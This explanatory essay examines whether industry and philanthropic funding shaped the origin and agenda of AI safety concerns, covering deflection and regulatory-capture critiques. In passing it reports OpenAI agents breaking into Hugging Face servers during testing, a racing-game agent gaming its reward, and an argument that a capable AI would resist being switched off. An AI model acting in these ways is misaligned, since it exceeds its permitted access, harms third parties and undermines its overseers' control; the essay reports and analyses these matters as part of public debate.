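# Whether industry funding has shaped the origin and agenda of AI safety concerns

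## What is in dispute and what would count as evidence

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, above all from advanced systems. Much of it concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People in the field worry particularly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. In May 2023 the heads of the top AI companies joined hundreds of professors in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some signatories were therefore warning about a technology their own companies sold, which is a large part of why the field's funding and motives are in dispute.

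Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) sets out the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. Developers often badly specify the goals they have to give a system. One program, trained to collect points in a racing game, learned to go round in circles instead of finishing the race. This is harmless in a game, but a system far more capable than people, with an equally badly specified goal, would have reason to keep itself running and control its surroundings, because both would help it reach the goal, and anyone trying to switch it off would be an obstacle.

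Present harms are the damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes and harm to users. The community that works mainly on these harms, and on fairness and accountability, is called AI ethics. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff treat AI ethics and AI safety as separate communities with overlapping aims, since both care about privacy, manipulation and independent audits. They add that this division does not accurately describe many individuals.

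Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, dispute this division. They argue that the name "AI safety" should cover all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, including bias and breaches of privacy. They also document that researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The definition matters because the boundaries of a field affect who counts as an expert and whom governments consult. The dispute over industry funding concerns the narrower field.

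The AI companies are firms that develop or sell advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and that supplies AI safety with staff and donors. The recipients include research groups such as Redwood Research and evaluators such as METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of companies' models. The advocacy groups include Public First Action, which works with US politicians of both parties on AI safeguards, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to development.

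There are four competing views. Some writers argue that talk of extinction deflects accountability for present harms, and others that it helps leading companies keep out rivals. A third group holds that a few wealthy donors built the field, and a fourth that the concern arose outside the industry altogether. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "funded by industry", which combines three questions. The question of origin is whether money produced the concern or people worried first and found funders later. The question of agenda is whether money steers what the field studies and which policies it proposes. The question of independence is whether groups that depend on the money can oppose the people who give it.

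Funding could have shaped either the origin or the agenda of AI safety concerns without shaping the other. A few amateurs could have thought of a danger without any company funding, and a rich donor could later have decided which parts of it were studied. A foundation could also have created a group and then left it free to criticize anyone, including the foundation.

### Four kinds of industry money

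The phrase "industry money" is as loose as "funded by industry". In the plainest case, an AI company pays directly through a grant or contract. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million for Public First Action in July, bringing its total to $40 million. It barred the group from using either gift to influence a candidate's election. AI companies fund the other side too. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) compared Anthropic's first gift, made in February, with the more than $125 million that an OpenAI-backed political fund had raised.

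Another source of funding is fortunes made in technology outside AI, and the main example is Moskovitz's, which came from Facebook. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models, so whether this money counts as coming from outside the AI industry depends partly on the date. But a fortune made from a social network did not depend on what anyone thought about AGI.

Fortunes held in AI company shares are a newer and potentially much larger source of funding. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That pledge was worth $112 billion when the company listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The founders have not pledged the money specifically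 to AI safety, and much of it may go to global health or other causes.

The remaining kind is gifts from AI company staff. Anthropic has 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of equity with further shares, though Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. "AI wealth" refers to both staff gifts and shareholders' fortunes. The co-founders fall into both categories because they still work at the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes another hybrid, a fund wholly owned by the company, to which it has committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. This commitment is a corporate gift whose value, about $75 billion at the listing valuation, changes with the share price.

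The four are worth separating because the givers stand to lose different things if a recipient succeeds in getting AI companies restrained. A company can decline to renew its grant. A donor whose fortune came from Facebook years ago would barely be affected. Someone whose wealth is in Anthropic stock may see it shrink, and a staff member also has an employer to consider.

The case of Redwood Research shows why it matters to distinguish the four kinds of money. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. None of that grant came from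 OpenAI. Coefficient's money is mostly Facebook money, and the couple behind it had invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. They moved the stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Treating all four kinds of money as one would obscure these differences and suggest that the industry had paid for its own investigator. If the grant influenced Redwood at all, it more likely made Redwood harsher towards OpenAI than more lenient.

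That answer may not last. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* tied the next wave of such philanthropy to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If Redwood depended on gifts of OpenAI shares, it would be in the position the critic feared.

### What a speaker's interest does to a warning

A warning about AI can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Judging a belief merely by its origin is the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes a closely related case, in which industrialists' own studies find that their factories' pollution is within legal limits. Those studies may be sound even though they serve the industrialists' interests.

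Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a belief's unreliable source does not show that the belief is false. An unreliable source gives answers that carry no information, like a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin would require a source that is wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare.

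The origin of a belief does matter when people cite the belief itself as evidence, for example by arguing that so many informed people fear AI that their fear must have some basis. This argument assumes that the danger best explains their fear. A critic can fairly offer another explanation, such as salaries, grants or a shared social circle, and Klement considers that reply legitimate. If the reply succeeds, it removes one argument for the danger, and the likelihood of the danger then depends on the rest of the evidence.

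The textbook chapter *Fallacies of relevance* makes a similar distinction using the courtroom. A lawyer may question a witness's character because the jury has only the witness's word to rely on, whereas anyone can test an argument without knowing who made it. Warnings about AI include both testimony and arguments. Anyone can examine the reasoning about badly specified goals. The 2023 statement gave no reasoning, only a sentence and a list of names, so the signatories' interests are directly relevant to it. Those interests differ between professors and chief executives.

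The same standard applies to people who play down the danger. Brookings, which discloses Meta as an unrestricted donor, argued in July 2025 that AI firms were not very close to building a system that could threaten us, and that present harms should come first. Meta's donation is a reason to check that estimate, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later is much better evidence against it.

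Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a speaker's interest takes away. The numbers that follow are invented. Start with a 20% chance that some danger is real. After a warning, the chance becomes

P(real | warning) = 0.2 × P(warning | real) ÷ [0.2 × P(warning | real) + 0.8 × P(warning | not real)]

An executive whose firm gains from the publicity would give the warning with probability 0.9 whether or not the danger were real. The executive's warning therefore leaves the probability that the danger is real at its starting value, 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.72), or 20%. A researcher who must give up valuable shares to speak would do so with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The researcher's warning raises the probability to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.04), or 71%.

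| Speaker (invented numbers) | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who would warn regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Executive who leans towards warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Researcher who gives up shares to warn | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| The same, in a circle prone to false alarms | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |

The self-interested warning is worthless as evidence in the first row, but it never lowers the probability below 20%. The researcher is less likely than either executive to speak up at all, but the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much more likely the person is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. A penalty for speaking helps only because it deters people who have no real danger to report.

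Silence can also be evidence. If the executive who leans towards warning says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 20% to about 6%. Building on a model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argued in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a leader making foreign policy can learn something from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation that a neutral adviser's could not provide. Applying this to AI companies requires knowing which way they are biased, and that is contested. A warning might frighten customers and invite regulation, or it might advertise the product's power and lead to rules that burden smaller rivals.

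Making a sacrifice also shows only that the speaker is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong together, as in the last row of the table. Counting the people who make sacrifices can mislead too. If two researchers reached their view separately and then each gave up shares, the chance would rise to 96%, but if the second had simply adopted the first one's opinion, it would stay at 71%. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". To the extent that this is true, its members' warnings provide fewer independent pieces of evidence than there are members.

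### What each question needs as evidence

Whether industry funding shaped the origin of AI safety concerns depends mostly on who described the danger, when, and who was paying them at the time. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned in 2014 of machines that might escape human control, so pledges made in 2026 cannot have prompted that warning. Money that arrived before a surge of concern did not necessarily cause it, because something else, such as rapid progress in AI, may have caused both. Publication dates can show where an idea came from, but money may still explain why that idea reached governments while others stayed on mailing lists.

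Evidence about the agenda starts with a record of who paid for what. Campos and Schiff put grants to the field from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, at $330 million by 2023. Its staff expect to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to their post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures hold "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and have blind spots, and that it had been slow to see the rising value of technical safety work. One organisation's judgement can therefore plausibly speed up or delay a whole line of research.

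Large sums do not show that any researcher changed topic. A donor may be funding work that researchers would have chosen anyway. It may also back honest researchers whose views already suit it, so that those views spread without anyone changing their mind, a process known as industrial selection. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing funded researchers with similar researchers who did not receive the money.

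Independence is harder to observe, because a group that never criticises its funder may be timid or may agree with it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares safety groups that depend on Anthropic-derived wealth to an institute that evaluates a drug company's products at the company's expense. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the dependence gradually weakens their ability to report that a drug does not work. Years without criticism therefore prove little. Better evidence comes from cases in which a group published a finding, backed a bill or turned down a gift despite having something to lose. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and has declined donations to protect its impartiality, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving). Likewise,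 a company gives better evidence of its convictions by supporting a rule that will cost it money than by making speeches.

All three questions require a comparison with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe. The best-known argument over such a comparison concerns $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI, though here the money went from a safety donor to an AI company. Critics within the field say the grant contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up a dangerous technology. Moskovitz and others reply, in Campos and Schiff's account, that OpenAI would have raised the sum elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant may have given safety more weight in the company's decisions. Indirect evidence could reduce the uncertainty, such as whether other donors were ready to give, how much of the budget the grant covered, and how comparable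 organisations fared without such a grant.

The comparison is easier to make for a group that has had one dominant backer from the start. Smith asked Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without philanthropy, and Berger said it clearly would not. Berger has an interest in that answer, but it may well be right. If so, Redwood exists because of philanthropic funding, but this doesn't show whether the funding also created the concern Redwood works on.

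## The view that extinction warnings deflect accountability for present harms

Critics who hold the deflection view say that warnings of extinction draw scrutiny away from the harm AI products already cause, and that AI companies encourage or at least welcome such warnings for that reason. This is a claim about agenda, meaning which harms people discuss and regulate. It could be true even if amateurs thought of the danger decades before any AI company existed.

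### The argument step by step

One of the fullest statements of the argument is *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making. It begins with the pressure on AI companies early in 2023. Politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination, deepfakes and the pollution of public information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Ryan Calo, a law professor, pointed out in Undark the same year that fixing such problems takes staff and money, and that investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics.

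Company leaders then pointed to a far larger danger. Elon Musk and several other executives backed a moratorium on developing further language models in March 2023, and in May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Kayser-Bril writes that none of the executives who called for the moratorium observed it, and suspects that they wanted something other than a pause. Calo argued that addressing the distant danger of extinction would cost very little compared with reversing AI's effects on jobs, inequality and the environment, because he expected the effort to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs.

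*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains why present harms look small next to extinction. People often rank dangers by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do. To take an invented figure, a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which outweighs any number of biased hiring decisions. If the harm of extinction counts as infinite, any probability above zero puts extinction first. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation should decide how a person lives. Governments can pass only so many laws each year and academics can study only so many risks, so a danger that always ranks first will crowd out the others.

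The company also presents itself as the only body able to manage the danger. An inspector can test a hiring program for bias today, but officials assessing a system that does not exist yet have to rely on forecasts from the people building it.

Finally, governments weaken the rules or make them voluntary. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that, a few months later, von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Similarly, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House at the end of September 2026, after weeks of warnings from AI executives.

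In both cases the softer rules followed the warnings, as the argument predicts, but neither case shows that the warnings caused them. In her speech, von der Leyen also urged legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, so at that point extinction risk had not displaced present harms in her own programme. Trump had answered calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States must beat China, a goal that would by itself give him reason to prefer voluntary standards.

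Kayser-Bril tries to close this gap with an analogy. In 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, a transport system of capsules that existed only in theory, and Kayser-Bril says he did so to derail a planned high-speed train in California. In both cases, a speculative idea competed for attention with a concrete concern. But the analogy depends on Musk's motive, which Kayser-Bril asserts without documenting. Even if Musk had that motive, it is weak evidence of why hundreds of people signed the extinction statement ten years later, many of them professors with no product to protect.

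### A plan or a convenience

The deflection view can mean that executives agreed on a strategy, or that the story of extinction spread because it was convenient, without anyone having to agree on anything. These two versions require different evidence.

The tobacco industry planned its strategy in December 1953, when the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided how to respond to the scientific evidence against smoking. Kayser-Bril raises the possibility that AI executives held a similar secret meeting in the spring of 2023, but offers no evidence of one and thinks it more likely that they saw the power of the extinction narrative and "pushed ahead". Politicians and journalists probably found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. Even the second explanation implies some intent, because in it the executives knowingly exploit the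 narrative.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever tech executives believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing known harms. She also finds it suspicious that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centers was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

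Two events that summer explain the timing of the executives' statements at least as well as the protests against data centers do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in early September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving.

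Alexander rejects outright the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, it is hard to maintain that the distraction was planned, since nobody in 2013 could have been diverting attention from chatbots that did not yet exist. His argument is weaker against the view that the warnings deflect attention without anyone planning it, because a sincere, long-held belief can later become useful to the person who holds it.

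Several critics consider the warnings sincere as well as convenient for the industry. Calo thought most signatories of the 2023 statement were genuinely concerned, and counted some of them as friends. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley's companies cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations no one else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it themselves. He complains that journalists reported Coxon's warning without asking much about where such claims come from. But he acknowledges that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with his magazine's description of the story as one "imposed by the AI industry itself".

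If nobody planned the deflection, some process must favour convenient stories over inconvenient ones. One possible model is industrial selection, in which funding spreads a view without changing anyone's mind. Companies could likewise give platforms and jobs to people whose worries happen to suit them. But if Kayser-Bril is right about politicians and journalists, much of the selection happens outside the companies, because extinction makes a better story than an error rate. Extinction warnings might then draw attention away from present harms with little influence from industry money.

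Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, shares the suspicion behind this view but does not drathe usual conclusion. His October 2026 article for the site, *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, describes an industry that calls its technology essential and inevitable while giving it a significant chance of exterminating humanity within a few years. He notes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, three overlapping communities with a strong interest in AI, are common among both the developers and those sounding the alarm.

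Two days later, in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall agreed that the risks might still be real. He found the proposals sensible in a report on AI risk by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government, but its footnotes led overwhelmingly to the same circle of writers, whom he did not trust. He complained that he could find no "reliable narrators". He still favoured strict public control of AI, modelled on the control of munitions and nuclear power, which is the opposite of letting companies escape accountability.

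### Soda, asbestos and industrial distraction

Other industries have deflected blame by paying for research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice known as industrial distraction. Coca-Cola funds extensive research into the link between a sedentary life and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research into the link between asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the scientists who studied it did honest and important work. The research still helped the tobacco companies, because people might blame a smoker's cancer on asbestos at work instead of cigarettes.

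Extinction warnings fit this pattern poorly. Industrial distraction offers a second cause for the same harm, as when obesity is attributed to lack of exercise rather than soda. Extinction warnings describe a second harm, and a future loss of control over AI does not explain why a hiring program rejected a qualified applicant. The warnings also attribute the danger to the company's own product, while the asbestos research pointed to somebody else's. In both cases, though, real work on one subject can take attention and money from another. Measurement is needed to determine whether extinction warnings have had that effect.

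Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a related practice in which companies shift blame from a product's design to its users. Fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. Meta, then called Facebook, produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarization. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, accuses AI companies of similarly shifting blame, but to the machine. Ringer argues that the companies want the public to believe their tools may set out on their own to destroy humanity, and that this obscures the people who deliberately decide to build them. One of Ringer's examples is the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

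Ringer's objection applies more to careless talk about AI than to concern about extinction. The usual argument for existential risk begins with developers who specify a system's goals badly, so the responsibility stays with them. Someone who accepts this argument has more reason to ask who designed OpenAI's test.

Tobacco companies exaggerated the benefits of cigarette filters, which only partly worked, to give the impression that they were solving the problem. The White House's voluntary AI standards could serve the same purpose if they reassure the public without constraining anyone. In that case, the standards would be a distraction whether or not the warnings that preceded them were true.

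### Why a company would call its own product deadly

Kayser-Bril uses tobacco mainly as a contrast with AI, because cigarette companies played down the danger of their product. The executives at the Plaza Hotel chose to ask for more evidence, and "more research is needed" became an industry mantra. Experts for Meta and YouTube used the same defence in a March 2026 trial, arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction. AI executives, by contrast, volunteer warnings of a danger that has not yet happened. Kayser-Bril calls this strategy radically new and observes that even the nuclear energy industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe.

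The history of other industries can be used against the deflection view. If every earlier industry with a dangerous product played down the danger, doing so was presumably in its interest. An AI company that publicizes the danger is either trying a new strategy or run by people who believe what they say. The critics' best reply is that AI companies still play down the harms they could be sued for today, as tobacco companies did. By that argument, the companies' responses to findings of bias, fraud or harm to children would be a better test of the deflection view than their statements about extinction.

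One objection to this view is that an executive's public warnings could help a plaintiff, because a company that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway is generally in a worse legal position than one that did not know. But the warnings are legally safe only while the danger is remote, since nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened. The break-in at Hugging Face made the danger less remote because it had an identifiable victim and was a small case of what the warnings describe, AI systems acting outside their developers' control. When Sam Altman of OpenAI says that "we could lose control", he is no longer drawing attention away from the harm his company has done.

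Some critics writing in autumn 2026 make a version of the argument that holds despite this. They say that the companies divert attention from the available remedies. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru argued that tech leaders lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, likewise urged politicians to use existing laws, and pointed to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Prosecutors and regulators can act on existing laws now, whereas new ones may take years to pass.

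Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" for a similar reason. The executives ask for national or even global rules, which are hard to achieve, and Barrett argues that this hides how much their companies could do by themselves. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September saying that the industry must slow down, Barrett replied that Amodei should slow down his own company.

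Part of this criticism is unfair, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Amodei therefore asked in his essay that the largest companies be free to coordinate. But Barrett also asks for testing strict enough that experimental models cannot break into other companies' servers, which any company can do on its own. The charge of deflection is most convincing when a company warns of a danger but does not take a precaution that it could take alone.

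Fear of extinction can also lead to calls for binding rules. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, concludes from the same series of alarming reports that we should be afraid and regulate aggressively. Barrett wants Congress to start with small, concrete rules against cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud, partly to prepare for drastic measures if they become necessary. Both writers treat the larger danger as a reason to hold companies accountable sooner.

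### The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had made a broader form of the argument in a 2024 article in *First Monday*. Gebru had herself done research on present harms, and Google fired her after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements popular in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The movements' aims include enhancing human beings with technology, settling space and protecting the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. It argues that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread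 among the people building AGI. It says the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps their makers "evade accountability".

The label "TESCREAL" groups together people who want opposite things. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that anyone delaying AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, such as that AI will be among the most important technologies in history, and that the label can help outsiders notice them. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, about voting and the rule of law, without having the same programme. Many effective altruists worry about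 AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

Yudkowsky's use of the word "safety" hardly serves AI companies, since his policy would stop their main work. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research. Torres therefore agrees with Yudkowsky on the measure that would hurt the companies most. The charge of evading accountability is more plausible against executives who talk about safety while continuing to build AI. They could use this language to evade accountability without believing in any of the seven movements or having any interest in the far future.

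Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since people who expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will put AI first, while others will worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that people who fear AI mostly think the danger is close and fairly likely, so they do not need Pascal's wager to justify their priorities. The deflection view depends on this factual question, because attention to a danger is a diversion only if the danger deserves less attention than it gets. Calo rested his case on the judgement that extinction by AI was very unlikely, as did Richards and colleagues. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of that time to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got around only one such effort, but the attack makes his confidence harder to share.

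## The view that the warnings help leading companies keep out rivals

Other critics, also concerned with the agenda of AI safety, think the leading AI companies want regulation because they expect it to hurt their competitors more than themselves. This would be regulatory capture, in which firms gain an advantage by shaping the rules meant to restrain them. On this view, warnings of extinction persuade governments to regulate advanced AI strictly, and established companies can meet strict rules more easily than start-ups can.

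### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle published the best-known model of such alliances in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he observed that businesses often want the protection regulation can give them. Magna Carta protected the weavers of thirteenth-century London by setting requirements for all cloth woven in the realm.

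The model takes its name from two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, as Lee recounts in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers did so because legal, taxed alcohol competed with their untaxed moonshine. The bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have persuaded any legislature, but the Baptists supplied a moral argument. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle adds that a carefully designed regulation can restrict competition while citizens believe it serves only the public.

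In Lee's account, the bootleggers did not create the Baptists' beliefs. Self-interested firms also support good rules. A maker of catalytic converters gains from limits on exhaust fumes, but the limits may still be worth having. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory crude and noted that scholars had used it to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American trade agreement. Because the pattern is common, finding it in AI policy does little to show whether a particular rule is bad.

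### How a fixed cost favours a large firm

Suppose that a new rule requires every AI developer, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on safety tests, security and lawyers, and that each firm's profit before the rule is 15% of its revenue.

| Invented firm | Revenue | Profit before the rule | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $50 million | $7.5 million | 20% | Loss of $2.5 million |
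| Mid-sized firm | $600 million | $90 million | 1.7% | $80 million |
| Leader | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.1% | $1.49 billion |

The start-up now loses money, while the leader gives up less than 1% of its profit. If enough start-ups closed to bring the leader another 1% in sales, or $100 million, the extra profit would be $15 million, more than the rule costs it. In general, a firm gains from a rule when

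cost of complying < profit margin × sales won from weakened rivals

A leading company that already does what the rule requires has no new costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this charge against Anthropic, writing that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to impose on the whole industry the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, which would make Amodei both a Baptist and a bootlegger. The model allows for that, although Yandle's story assigns the two roles to different people.

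### The accusation, from Andreessen to Sacks

The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's model to AI in June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Andreessen (2023) called the sincere campaigners Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source software. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and gave banking as an example. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" after the 2008 crisis, but the largest banks grew larger after Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. Banks can grow for many reasons, so the example is suggestive at best. He also suspected that people paid salaries or grants to criticise AI are bootleggers in disguise, which stretches the term to cover nearly everyone who disagrees with him.

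Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng made a narrower argument that October about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or alter it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would end open AI research. He feared the catastrophe of a handful of companies controlling AI. Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. He singled out licensing as a harmful remedy.

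Their argument would apply even if the paperwork cost little. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or block a dangerous user, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. If a law held developers responsible for whatever others later did with their models, publishing a powerful one might become too risky for anybody, and start-ups that build on free models would lose their supply.

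Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. His case is evidence against the idea that big companies invented the fear, but it is consistent with Yandle's model, which requires sincere believers like him.

Two years later the charge came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also mainly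 blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei rejected the charge a week later in a fuller statement and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Amodei argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

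The point about customers answers only part of the objection. A start-up that pays to build its product on Anthropic's models is a customer, but one that trains its own model or runs someone else's open model is a competitor. Rules for model developers would burden the competitors but not the customers. The exemption is a better reply because it would cover most start-ups of both kinds.

By September 2026, when several AI executives were calling for a slowdown, the accusation had spread across the political spectrum. In *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, published in *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) argues that AI firms cite unproven warnings of extinction to justify restricting smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, Doescher (2026) argues that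 Anthropic has a motive to seek regulation because it needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

Stoller (2026) describes the same pressure from the left in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*. The companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and they compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese open models. Stoller thought they were probably unprofitable, though Karpf says Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. Profitable or not, a company in a price war has a reason to welcome a rule that removes the cheapest seller. This gives the leading companies a motive, but it does not show that the motive produced the warnings.

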